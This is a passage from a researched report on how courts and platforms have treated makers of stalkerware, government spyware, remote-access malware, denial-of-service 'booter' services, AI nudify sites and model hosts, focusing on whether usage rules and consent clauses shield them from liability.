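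In April 2026 a judge fined Fleming $5,000, a hundredth of Akbar's fine, and imposed no prison time beyond the day he had already served. The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* notes that he was the first stalkerware manufacturer convicted in the United States since 2014. Section 2512 gives prosecutors a broad test that a disclaimer can hardly defeat, but sellers had little reason to fear it with two convictions in twelve years. Malwarebytes thinks Fleming's plea could lead to further cases.

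### App stores and advertising

Google tightened its rules on monitoring apps in 2020. Its app store, Google Play, came to accept them only for parents or for companies managing their own devices. Developers could not present an app as a secret surveillance tool or hide what it did, and the app had to show a permanent notification and an identifiable icon. These rules do not depend on knowing whom the buyer will monitor, because a compliant app is visible to the person being monitored, even if that person is the wife of a jealous husband who installed it.

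Google's advertising rule had a wider gap. From August 2020 it banned advertisements for products meant to track someone without authorisation, but it exempted products designed for parents to monitor their underage children. A seller could try to qualify by changing its advertisement without changing its software. Google also enforced the rule imperfectly. In 2021 it removed advertisements from several spyware makers that had encouraged people to spy on their partners.

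App-store rules also do not apply to apps that customers download from a seller's own website. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), by Eva-Maria Maier, Leonie Tanczer and Lukas Daniel Klausner, compared 20 parental-control apps from Google Play with 20 from elsewhere. Of the 20 from elsewhere, eight had technical signs associated with stalkerware and half had no privacy policy. Some parents may prefer such apps because Google Play forbids hidden monitoring, so the comparison does not show that the makers intended them for abusive partners.

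Demand continued after the new rules. The security firm Kaspersky found stalkerware on the phones of 31,031 of its users in 2023, about 6% more than in 2022. The total number of victims is unknown, because this count includes only people who had installed Kaspersky's software.

### NSO Group's limits on governments

The Israeli company NSO Group sells far more powerful spyware to governments. Its main product, Pegasus, can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then read messages and switch on the microphone and camera. In a letter about its human rights policies, NSO said that customers must agree to use Pegasus "only for the prevention or investigation of crimes and terrorism" and not to violate human rights. They must also report possible misuse immediately, and NSO can suspend or end their service.

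In principle, this restriction is much stronger than a consent checkbox. NSO knows who its customers are and gives them technical support, so it can both learn about misuse and punish it. A company spokesperson said that NSO had ended three contracts for violations of its human rights policies, according to Axios' *Controversial spyware firm claims new human rights safeguards* (2019). If so, NSO enforced the restriction in at least some cases.

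But the agency that must report misuse is the one that committed it, so it has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Axios also reports that Mexico used Pegasus against inappropriate targets, including government officials and other supporters of a tax on soda. In 2021 the US Commerce Department placed NSO on a trade restriction list after finding that it had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. SecurityWeek reports that NSO has denied wrongdoing and argued that it is not responsible for how customers use its products.

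### WhatsApp's suit against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, alleging that it had sent malware through WhatsApp's system to about 1,400 phones and other devices. NSO first claimed immunity, arguing that it had acted for foreign governments. MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules* reports that two courts rejected the claim and the Supreme Court refused to hear NSO's appeal.

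Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California then ruled for WhatsApp on liability without a trial, in *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). NSO had built a modified version of the WhatsApp app that sent messages through WhatsApp's servers. These messages collected technical details about the target's phone that an ordinary user could not have obtained, and then installed Pegasus. Hamilton held that this exceeded NSO's authorised access under federal and California hacking laws. NSO had redesigned Pegasus to evade detection after WhatsApp fixed the weakness, and she considered that enough to prove intent.

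NSO used the usual defence of blaming the user, arguing that its government clients had obtained the information. Hamilton briefly rejected this argument because the federal hacking law also applies to anyone who conspires to commit the offence. NSO therefore could not avoid liability by leaving its clients to operate Pegasus.

The only usage restrictions Hamilton enforced were those in WhatsApp's own terms of service, which forbid users to reverse-engineer its software, send harmful code or collect information about other users. NSO argued that the terms were vague and that WhatsApp had waived them by not enforcing them against anyone else. It also suggested that it might have reverse-engineered the software before accepting the terms. Hamilton rejected these arguments, noting that NSO had withheld evidence about when it agreed to the terms and had not plausibly explained how it could have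 obtained the software without agreeing to them.

In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. Judge Hamilton cut the punitive award to $4,002,471 in *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Appeals court precedent limited her to nine times the compensatory damages unless NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious", and she thought there had been too few cases about unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to say that it was. The same order permanently barred NSO from WhatsApp, but the injunction covers no other platform and does not bind NSO's government customers.

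NSO opposed the injunction, arguing that governments use Pegasus only for law enforcement. It supported this largely with newspaper articles and asked Hamilton to ignore articles about misuse, but she disregarded both kinds. She had already kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury, and she also treated the targets as roughly 1,400 people about whom nothing was known.

The ruling concerns what NSO did to WhatsApp, so it does not settle whether NSO's customers used the spyware only against crime and terrorism, whether NSO enforced that limit, or whether strict enforcement would have reduced its liability. A supplier that breaks into another company's system is liable for the break-in even if its customers have promised to use the results lawfully. That reasoning would not apply to a company whose product made abuse easier without breaking into any system.

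### What has happened since the injunction

NSO has appealed against the rulings on liability, damages and the injunction, and the appeals court could still change the outcome. The parties were still submitting written arguments in May 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in support of holding spyware companies liable (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

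WhatsApp has struggled to enforce the injunction. It asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, relying on a Meta engineer who had linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO by their technical and behavioural patterns. Hamilton refused in October 2026 because WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had withheld details of its methods so that spyware companies could not learn to evade them. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now objected that judges who demand such details would give the spyware industry "complete impunity".

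People whom NSO's customers have spied on are in a weaker position than WhatsApp because they have no servers for NSO to break into and no contract with NSO. Journalists from El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO over Pegasus attacks on them. A judge dismissed their case in 2024 because the events were almost entirely foreign. An appeals court revived it, but the trial court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal.

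## Remote-control malware and paid denial-of-service attacks, 2012–2025

Spyware sellers claimed to serve parents and employers, while sellers of remote administration tools and denial-of-service attacks claimed to serve computer professionals. Remote administration tools let someone control a computer from elsewhere. IT departments use them to repair staff computers, but an intruder who secretly installs one can read the victim's files and switch on the camera. Denial-of-service attacks flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Many sellers of these attacks said that customers could test only their own systems. Sellers in both trades commonly had rules against misuse, and at least one enforced his.

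### NanoCore and the cancelled licences

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, began writing the remote administration tool NanoCore in late 2012 and sold it for $25. According to The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, he hoped that school IT staff, tech support firms and parents would buy it. But he announced it on HackForums, a site where beginners discussed how to break into computers, and many of his customers wanted it for that purpose.

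Huddleston told them that NanoCore "does not permit illegal use" and that he did not want to see words like "slave" and "infect". He enforced this with Net Seal, a licensing system he had written earlier that let developers switch off copies of their programs, and disabled NanoCore for buyers he caught hacking. When tutorials on infecting victims appeared on YouTube, he made NanoCore display the user's licence number so that he could cancel the copy in the video. He also removed the functions that stole passwords and recorded keystrokes, and one customer complained that nobody buys such a tool "with the main features taken out".

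Grokster, by comparison, never blocked a user. Huddleston's measures seem to have had some effect, since a few customers took revenge by sending him fraudulent payments. Others cracked the licensing system and spread pirated copies, and security companies saw a surge in attempted intrusions after each new copy appeared.

The FBI arrested Huddleston in early 2017 for conspiracy and aiding and abetting computer intrusions. Aiding and abetting requires more than the general knowledge that was enough to convict Lana Acty of selling bongs. In a plea agreement from a later case, the U.S. Department of Justice listed as one element that the defendant acted "with the knowledge and intention of helping" someone commit the crime. A seller who sincerely forbade hacking would therefore have a real defence.

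Prosecutors relied partly on the fact that Huddleston sold NanoCore on HackForums, which the indictment named eight times. The evidence about Net Seal was more damaging. Krebs on Security (2017), a security news site, quotes the prosecutors' allegation that he had supplied the system to Zachary Shames, who sold a program that secretly recorded keystrokes. More than 3,000 people had used Shames's program to break into over 16,000 computers, and Shames had made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston. If so, Huddleston was using the same system to cut off some hackers and to help another sell his malware.

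Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, also doubted that the cancellations showed what Huddleston said they did. Net Seal stopped people from using NanoCore without paying, so Huddleston had a commercial reason to use it whether or not he cared about crime. She thought selling NanoCore on HackForums while scolding buyers for spying was, at best, extraordinarily naive.

The cancellations still made him a sympathetic defendant. Mark Rumold of the EFF expected the government to struggle with the case and guessed that it would need either a trial or a very favourable plea deal. Huddleston believed that the FBI had searched his computer for chats showing collusion with hackers and found none. But prosecutors later produced Skype logs showing that he routinely helped buyers figure out how to secretly compromise computers, according to a Krebs on Security article reposted on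 Vulners.

In July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting and admitted that he had intended his products to be used maliciously, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017). No court weighed the cancelled licences against the chats. The cancellations were good evidence when only his public posts could be read, because they were costly and matched what he said. They became much weaker evidence once his private messages showed him helping with the conduct he had banned.

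### LuminosityLink and its support team

Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, to more than 6,000 customers for $39.99 each. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Plea Agreement* (2018), he admitted that he had called it a legitimate tool for systems administrators while knowing that many customers used it on computers without permission. Administrators need to reach many computers at once, and CyberScoop's *LuminosityLink malware author pleads guilty* quotes advertising that appealed to this need. The same article notes that the security firm Proofpoint found a "very aggressive key logger" in the program in 2015.

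Other parts of Grubbs's marketing made little sense for administrators. He promoted the program's ability to install itself without notifying anyone, steal website passwords and stop security software from removing it. It could also use victims' computers and electricity to earn virtual currency. A company's IT department already has permission to access the company's computers, so it has little reason to hide the software it installs.

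Grubbs also answered customers' private questions about controlling victims' computers without detection. He recruited at least 19 HackForums users as a volunteer support team, knowing that many of the people they helped wanted to break into computers.

Like Huddleston, Grubbs ran a licensing system, but the plea agreement mentions it only as a way to make every user pay. After PayPal banned him for selling malware, he had another account holder collect the money and pass most of it on. When he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he hid his laptop, a phone and a debit card and warned the account holder to "clean your room".

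Grubbs received 30 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*. IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?* reports that Huddleston received 33 months. Huddleston's efforts to police his customers evidently did not earn him a much lighter sentence than Grubbs, who had helped his customers avoid detection. The comparison is rough because the two men pleaded guilty to different crimes and Huddleston's case also covered Net Seal.

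### The danger to security research

Huddleston's supporters thought the government had charged the wrong person. Travis Morrissey, his lawyer at the bail hearing, compared him to a handgun manufacturer blamed for a liquor store robbery. Techdirt's *FBI Arrests Creator Of Remote Access Tool* objected that the FBI was pursuing the tool's creator rather than the people abusing it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Daily Beast that when prosecutors can't find anonymous criminals, they sometimes charge people they can identify instead. He also warned of a chilling effect on developers, who can never be sure what prosecutors will do.

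A rule that treated a program's features as proof of guilt would put security researchers at particular risk, since they write programs that break into computers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Readers commenting on the Krebs article brought up Metasploit, a well-known toolkit of this kind whose developers had not been arrested. One commenter wrote that he made research tools that attackers could use, and asked whether he should be concerned. Anthony Kasza of the security firm Palo Alto Networks said the features of remote administration tools are neither malicious nor benign in themselves.

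The NanoCore case did not rest on such a rule. Rumold did not read the government as claiming that selling a remote administration tool is illegal, and said the EFF would have been very interested if it had. Huddleston complained of a double standard, since hackers also abuse commercial tools such as TeamViewer. But TeamViewer's makers had not launched it on a hacking forum, and nobody had produced messages showing that they helped intruders.

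This may still be little comfort to a developer who works alone. Rumold acknowledged that no precise set of facts separates selling a lawful tool from joining a criminal conspiracy. Guilty pleas also keep courts from deciding where that line is. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, pleaded guilty in 2019 to two of ten counts, both related to writing malware. His plea left the larger question open, according to *Marcus Hutchins plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code is illegal* (2019). The material in his case included 150 pages of chats with one other person, according to Krebs on Security's *Bot Roundup* (2018), so his case, too, might have depended more on messages than on code.

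### "Stress testing" other people's systems

Sites that sell denial-of-service attacks are called "booters", because they boot people off the internet, or, more politely, "stressers". The sites claimed to offer network operators a legitimate service, testing whether a website can survive a flood of traffic. Most of the sites that FBI agent Elliott Peterson reviewed tried to use their terms to absolve themselves of responsibility for customers' attacks. Some forbade customers from flooding any address they did not own.

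Peterson's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Matthew Gatrel, who ran the booter DownThem, called such language "essentially a pretense." One reason was that the sites produced their largest attacks by bouncing traffic off strangers' servers, which multiplied it on the way to the target. Because the owners of those servers had not agreed to this, the product could not lawfully deliver even the use the rule described. A customer who attacked only his own website would still be misusing other people's equipment.

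Peterson's second reason was that many booters, including DownThem, offered tools for finding a target's internet address. Someone testing his own server would already know its address. He might conceivably want to check whether outsiders could find it, but one of DownThem's tools looked people up by their Skype usernames, which has no obvious use in a stress test.

To launch an attack through DownThem, a customer entered the target's address and chose a method and duration. Peterson describes no step that required customers to prove they owned the target. A real testing company could ask for proof, such as by having the customer place a code on the website. DownThem did threaten to suspend users of its "Free Server" plan for "chronic abuse", but "abuse" probably meant overusing the plan. In a message to customers, DownThem boasted that it could affect "EVERY SINGLE ONE OF YOUR TARGETS".

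Gatrel's co-administrator, Juan Martinez, tried a version of the own-systems defence when Peterson interviewed him, saying that his attacks were tests on servers he controlled at OVH, a large hosting company. Peterson asked whether OVH had given permission, and Martinez asked whether OVH even gave such permission. Someone who rents a server can agree to an attack on it, but not on behalf of the company whose network has to carry the traffic.

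Martinez pleaded guilty in August 2021, but Gatrel went to trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Convicted of Federal Criminal Charges* summarises the evidence from the nine-day trial. Gatrel had advised customers on how best to knock particular targets offline and get around protection services. To win over prospective customers, he often attacked their intended victims himself and sent screenshots as proof. DownThem's records showed more than 200,000 attacks, on targets including homes, schools and banks.

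The jury convicted him on all three counts, and he received two years in prison, as The Record's *Illinois man behind DDoS attack service given 2-year prison sentence* reports. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict sets no rule about a booter's terms. But it would have been hard for any clause to outweigh evidence that the owner personally attacked strangers as a sales demonstration.

### Cutting off PayPal

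Booters were also vulnerable to other companies' terms. PayPal prohibited merchants from accepting payments for abusive services, and Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, measured the effect of PayPal enforcing that rule. They found 60 booters that accepted PayPal, tracked them for about six weeks in spring 2014, and selected 23 that could take PayPal payments at least half of that time. They then reported the booters' accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze the accounts and others it found itself.

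Before the reports began, 70–80% of the 23 services could take PayPal payments on a given day. That share fell to about half within a day or two and later fluctuated between 10% and 30%. PayPal was unavailable 63% of the time during the intervention, up from 20% before it. The services replaced their PayPal accounts after three or four days on average, instead of about eight. They lost whatever money PayPal had frozen, and seven of the 23 closed.

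Most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin and seem to have lost customers as a result. Lizard Stresser, a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, converted less than 2% of its registered users into paying subscribers, compared with 15% and 23% for two booters that took PayPal. Press coverage may have drawn curious people to Lizard Stresser who never meant to pay, but 42 of its 225 support tickets came from users who wanted to buy with PayPal.

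The study had no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. It measured whether booters could accept payments, not how many attacks took place. The surviving booters adapted by disguising where their payments came from or by making each customer ask for payment details. Karami and colleagues concluded that the pressure would work only with constant monitoring. Four years later, Peterson wrote that Bitcoin and similar currencies had become the usual way to pay, though DownThem still appeared to accept PayPal.

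### Seizing the domains

In December 2018 the FBI and foreign police seized the web addresses of 15 booters. According to Krebs on Security (2021), they wanted to teach people that hiring an attack is illegal, destabilise the trade and reduce demand, but almost three years later it was unclear whether the operation had achieved any of these aims with lasting effect. Krebs on Security's article on Gatrel's sentence (2022) reported that experts still attributed the vast majority of daily denial-of-service attacks worldwide to the remaining booters.

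This is partly because some booters with different names were storefronts for the same attack servers, so an operator who lost one address could keep the servers. Gatrel also ran AmpNode, a hosting business, and estimated that at least half of its customers were probably running attack services. Closing AmpNode could therefore disrupt more booters than seizing a single booter's address.

US authorities seized about four dozen more addresses in December 2022 and charged six men, according to Krebs on Security. Prosecutors said that one of the seized services, IPStresser, had more than two million registered users and had launched 30 million attacks. That is about 150 times as many attacks as DownThem launched. IPStresser's operators, too, had called their service a stresser.

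## Nudify services: their rules, their design and the suits against operators, 2019–2026

Nudify services have no real trade to point to, as booter operators had with stress testing. In June 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, the first famous nudify service, a desktop program that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Press coverage brought him customers and criticism, and he withdrew the program within days, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. He had put watermarks on the images but did not think they were enough.

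DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues. They also cite an early study that found the program could not make images of men because its training pictures showed only women. After the program ended, at least five of the operators San Francisco sued in 2024 used "deepnude" in their advertising.

### From a program to websites and bots

For some years the main alternative was face-swap software, which took considerable skill to use, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the forum 4chan. Diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing random noise, changed this. Developers released some of them openly, and other people trained them further on pornography. As the San Francisco City Attorney points out in the complaint, the earlier releases keep circulating even after a developer adds safeguards to a new one.

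A nudify service runs a model of this kind on photos that customers upload, so they need no skill and never handle the model themselves. The model detects the clothes and body in a photo, keeps the face, and fills in a predicted nude body.

Some services are websites and others are bots in the messaging app Telegram. The bots often vanish, and customers seem used to it. *It Takes a Forum* quotes a Reddit discussion from October 2025 in which one user asked what had happened to a bot. Another regretted the unused credits and hoped the bot would return, as a different bot used to after it had been taken down. A third posted a referral link to an alternative.

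*The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, by the research organisation ISD, reports almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025, ranging from 375 for the smallest site to almost 4 million for the largest. ClothOff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits to its main domain in October 2025, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) in Indicator, a publication about digital deception. In July 2025, Indicator estimated that 85 sites together might be making up to $36 million a year. That figure is much less certain than the traffic counts because the operators publish no accounts.

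### How the services earn money

All 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied charged for their services. Eight would make a nude image for free, but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark. Two of the operators in the San Francisco case instead showed the woman in a bikini or lingerie for free and charged for the nude. Either way, the customer uploads a particular woman's photo and sees a partial result before deciding whether to pay.

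At the lowest paid tier, the full image cost an average of 31 cents, with prices ranging from 6 cents to a dollar. Seven sites offered much the same features to every subscriber but gave bigger discounts on extra credits at higher tiers. Eight kept some features for higher tiers, and four charged a single price, averaging $16 a month. The outlier employed people to make the images with AI tools and charged at least $20 per image.

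Customers also do much of the advertising. Five sites gave users two or three free credits for bringing in a new user. *It Takes a Forum* identified 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned a nudify app, about two-thirds of whom also posted a referral link. One post drew 380 replies containing such links, some of them probably from automated accounts.

ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) explains that affiliates usually earn their commission through tracked links, so the operator knows which affiliate brought in each customer. An operator might excuse a post promising nudes of anyone at all by saying that an affiliate wrote it, but if he objected to the promise, he could stop paying that affiliate.

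Five of the 20 sites sold access to their image model through an API, which lets other software use the model. Prices ran from $20 to $299, and the most expensive offer came with a manager and a marketing plan for the buyer's own nudify site. Resale weakens a consent rule further because the reseller's customers have no contract with the company running the model. Gibson and colleagues warn that operators could also use resale to hide behind a chain of shell companies.

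### What 20 sites said about consent

Gibson and colleagues built their sample from lists kept by campaigning organisations and from "top nudifying apps" articles on Google, stopping when new articles produced no new names. They found 24 sites, 20 of which were still online in July 2024. Two researchers separately recorded what a visitor would see on ten of them. Their records agreed closely, so one researcher did the rest.

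The team uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical to give such sites even their own pictures or stock images. Their study is therefore good evidence of what the sites published but weaker evidence of which images their software would reject. For example, the team could not have detected a hidden filter for children's faces. San Francisco's allegation that sites accepted any image helps fill this gap.

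The ten sites that required consent in their terms usually did so in one sentence that also covered age. One version began "You can't use others photos without their permission". Seven sites required the person in the photo to be an adult, and all seven said so only in the terms of service.

Four sites let visitors start making images without logging in. The operator of such a site would struggle to show that a particular visitor had agreed to its terms, or even seen them, and would also struggle to ban that visitor.

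The sites' text was clearer about whom customers were expected to undress, and fourteen sites mentioned only women or girls. Two used phrases such as "your girlfriend", which could describe a partner who has agreed but could equally suggest that her agreement is unnecessary.

Some people may well use these services with consent, and Gibson and colleagues would allow such use if a site could verify it. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban, arguing that the function "serves no good purpose". ISD's study of online requests for fake nudes supports that view, since it found that control, power and the wish to humiliate the target were important motives. But public requests are a skewed sample, because they would not include a couple using a site privately.

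The sites' handling of photos is further evidence that their operators gave little thought to the people depicted. Of the 17 sites where the researchers could open an account, only one let them delete it. The researchers found no information on any site about what happened to uploaded photos. A woman who agreed to one image and then changed her mind would have had no obvious way to withdraw her photo.

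### ClothOff's promises

ClothOff claims to do more than make users tick a box. According to Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, ClothOff told Fox News that using it to make sexual images of children was "technically impossible". It also claimed to block any attempt involving minors or "non-consenting individuals", and said its safety measures were "more serious" than those of most social networks. It compared criticism of the service to the early reaction to Photoshop.

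One nudify service marketed itself with the slogan "undress anyone", New Jersey 101.5 reports. Customers could also pay to put the person in pornographic poses. Most Photoshop customers use it for things other than making fake nudes, so it is a poor comparison.

The claim about minors could be true, since software can estimate age from a face, though it makes mistakes. The claim about consent is much harder to believe, because a photo doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to anything. ClothOff would need to identify her and ask.

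According to the lawsuit described below, people used ClothOff in September 2023 to make sexual images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17. This does not prove ClothOff's statement false, because the statement came about two years later and ClothOff could have added filters in between. If it did, it could easily have said when it added them and how they worked.

The Guardian linked the service to Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings from Belarus. The lawsuit names them as the people who developed and oversee it, and names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands, as the business behind it.

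### San Francisco's suit

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, in what city officials called the first case of its kind. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the previous six months. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* reported that the city did not yet know who owned many of the sites.

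California's unfair competition law lets the city attorney sue on behalf of the public, so no victim has to prove which site made her picture, which few could do. Yvonne Meré, the chief deputy city attorney, said the images carry no marks linking them to a website. Some sites do add watermarks, but customers can pay to have them removed, which makes the images harder to trace.

Seven of the 11 operators sued by the San Francisco City Attorney, running 12 of the 16 sites, purported to require consent. The City Attorney alleged that each of these sites accepted any image and verified nothing. For four of the seven, the complaint contrasted the rule with a slogan such as "undress any photo". For the remaining four of the 11, it mentioned no consent rule and simply alleged that they failed to verify consent. The city made the same main claim against all 11, so on its theory having a consent rule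 made no difference.

The complaint also accuses seven operators of making images of girls under 18 and of failing to use available technology to detect them. A consent rule is useless against this accusation, because a child cannot consent. One site invited customers to "pick age, body type, and more".

Defirex, an Estonian company, probably had the best chance of defending its rule, which required consent. It advertised "highly-realistic AI nudes in a few clicks" without specifying whose. In its complaint, the city did not accuse Defirex of making images of children, and it alleged only "on information and belief" that paying customers could undress a woman's photo there, meaning that it believed this but had not confirmed it directly. If Defirex had argued that it was running a service for consenting adults, the city would have needed evidence beyond the advertising slogan.

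In March 2025 the city filed an amended complaint that named more of the owners and raised the number of sites to 22. A judge approved the settlement with Briver that May. The $100,000 penalty was the first money the case produced, but Briver's two sites had only about 5.5 million of the roughly 220 million visits listed in the original complaint.

City Attorney David Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants (formally delivered the lawsuit to them) by February 2026. It was still trying to serve Gaofan Xu. Briver and Richard Tang had settled. Chiu expected default judgments, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond, against at least Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs.

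Eleven sites had shut down by then, "at least in California", though a site closed only to Californians can still operate elsewhere. The closures help the people whose photos customers would have uploaded, but they do not mean that a court had rejected the 11 sites' terms. The San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, credits some domain registrars and registries, the companies that manage web addresses, with helping to take sites down during the investigation. Chiu has since put pressure on larger companies, including Apple and Google. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that his office sent both companies letters about 13 apps in July 2026.

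### Meta's suit against Joy Timeline

In June 2025, Meta announced a suit in Hong Kong to stop Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms. Meta said that it had repeatedly removed the company's advertisements and that the company kept getting around its review process.

As in WhatsApp's case against NSO, the rules at issue were the platform's own. An advertiser that breaks Meta's rules cannot excuse itself by saying it told its customers to get consent, which makes the case simpler for Meta. If Meta wins, Joy Timeline loses an important way of finding customers. But the case is less useful to anyone else, because the court would not need to decide whether CrushAI is lawful, and the women in the photos would get nothing.

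### A teenager sues ClothOff

The New Jersey plaintiff was 14 when a classmate used ClothOff on a beach photo from her social media, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. The fake nude kept her face and spread through group chats. She was 17 when she sued ClothOff's alleged operators in federal court in October 2025, with help from a clinic at Yale Law School.

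She had already tried suing the user. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that the earlier case was meant to find out what had happened and which images were involved. But it included claims under federal child pornography laws, and people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. This is a practical weakness in the argument that victims should pursue the user instead of the toolmaker, because the user may be the only person who can say which tool he used and what it showed him, and he has a strong reason not to.

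The suit against ClothOff focuses on its design. According to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025), the complaint accuses the defendants of offering the service without the safeguards needed to prevent abusive images. Vogt thinks existing law is sufficient, including product liability, which can hold a maker responsible for harm from a defective product. If a court accepts that ClothOff is a product with a defective design, a usage restriction in its terms would do little to fix the defect.

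The complaint also includes a TikTok advertisement for ClothOff from November 2023. Advertising would help rebut an argument that the classmate had misused the service, since undressing a girl he knew is hard to distinguish from undressing "anyone".

ClothOff's public statement about its filters could help it more than a consent clause would, if the statement is true. An expert could examine and test the filters and find out when ClothOff installed them. But if the filters do not exist or barely work, the statement becomes evidence that ClothOff knew what safeguards it needed and misled people about having them.

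The plaintiff wants the website removed from the internet and its content erased. Indicator expects the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle, because it makes them hard to serve and a judgment even harder to enforce. If the case goes ahead, she may learn who else is involved. Her complaint alleges that several other nudify services run on ClothOff's API.

### Why operators rarely defend their terms

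How the defendants responded to the San Francisco suit seems to depend partly on where they are based. Briver gave an address in New Mexico, and it settled. Itai Tech is registered in Britain and Defirex in Estonia, and both were heading for default judgments. Their five sites together had about a third of the visits in the original complaint. Three cases are not many, but the pattern makes sense, because an American judgment is a much less serious problem for a company with no American bank accounts.

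Defending the terms in court would also be risky. An operator who claims to enforce a consent rule has to expect requests for records of his bans, customer messages and income. Private messages ruined the defence of the NanoCore developer, even though he had cancelled some abusers' licences. A nudify operator with no bans to show would be in a weaker position. Any operator who mounted this defence would also have to identify himself, which may matter more to him than the fine, since several of the laws San Francisco cited carry criminal penalties in some form or have criminal counterparts.

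Cryptocurrency payments make it easier to stay hidden. At least 16 of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study accepted cryptocurrency, five of them accepted nothing else, and four gave 10–20% discounts for using it.

Plaintiffs sometimes cannot name the operator. More than a dozen parents in Pennsylvania and their daughters sued a private school and several unnamed AI companies over hundreds of fake images of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The school is the only defendant identified in that description, and it may be held responsible for its response to the images while no one is held responsible for the tool that made them.

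Plaintiffs who can name a service's operator may still not know who built its models. In *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, the plaintiffs sued CreatorCore, which they say used AI to make nude images of unsuspecting women and girls, and FAL, which hosted the models. They listed the makers of two models as "John Doe" because they could not tell whether "Bytedance" and "WAN" were other companies' products or just names FAL had given its own.

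### What the courts have yet to decide

A default judgment can close a site and impose a penalty, but it is a poor guide to later cases because the court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations when nobody disputes them. Settlements like Briver's are no more useful as guides.

One unresolved issue is whether a nudify site distributes an image when it returns the image to the customer who uploaded the photo. Most of the laws San Francisco relied on concern disclosure or distribution, and legislators usually had in mind someone who posts or sends a picture. The city alleged that the operators distribute images to their users or, alternatively, that they aid and abet users who share the images. An operator could reply that the law does not cover a picture that only one customer sees, and that he also forbade the customer to make it without permission.

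A consent rule would matter most to the aiding and abetting claim, which depends on what the operator knew and meant to assist. San Francisco alleges that all of the operators knew their sites' primary purpose. A court would probably readily believe that of a site that promised nudes of "her" as a substitute for dates. It might hesitate over a site with neutral advertising, like Defirex. The city would then need evidence about actual customers, which is hard for outsiders to get and which a defendant in default does not provide.

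None of these cases has involved a site that really checks consent, so no court has decided whether identity documents and face matching would be enough. An operator who wanted to serve only consenting adults would have to pay for the checks and would lose customers to sites without them, without knowing whether a court would accept the checks as a defence.

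## Model hosts and licences that forbid abuse, 2022–2026

People who don't want to pay a nudify service can download an image model and make fake nudes on their own computers. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open-weight image models, in 2022, and Black Forest Labs released a rival, Flux, in August 2024. Stability AI relied on a licence that forbade abuse, and the websites where people share modified versions had their own rules.

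### A small file for one person's likeness

A general image model was trained on few pictures of most people, so it can't draw a convincing likeness of a user's classmate or colleague. Someone can train it further on photos of that person, but retraining the whole model takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less because it leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged and trains only small grids of extra numbers inserted into its layers. The result is a small add-on file, also called a LoRA, that works with the original model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that many creators had used as few as 20 photos, and that one tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card. Users can combine a LoRA of a person with another that enables the model to draw nudity.

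Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host these files. A nudify site makes the image itself, but a host only supplies the file, and the user makes pictures later on a machine the host cannot see. The file also has more innocent uses than an undressing tool, since a LoRA of an actress can put her in a spacesuit. But a host often knows whom a file depicts, because creators usually name it after the person, while a nudify site rarely knows who is in a photo.

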